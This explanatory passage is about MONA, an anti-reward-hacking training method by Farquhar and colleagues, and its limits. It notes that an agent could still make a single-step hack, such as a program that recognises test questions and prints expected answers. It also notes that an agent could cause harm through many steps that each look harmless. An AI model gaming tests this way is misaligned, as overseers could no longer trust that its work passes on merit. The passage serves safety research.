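Even with a good overseer, the method reduces performance, because an agent trained this way won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see, even a good one. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They thought the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA, and meant it for much more capable systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

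MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. This prevents a single disastrous step, but not harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless. If a factory's overseer approves dumping each day's waste in the lake because one more load won't do any harm, the agent will learn to dump waste there every day.
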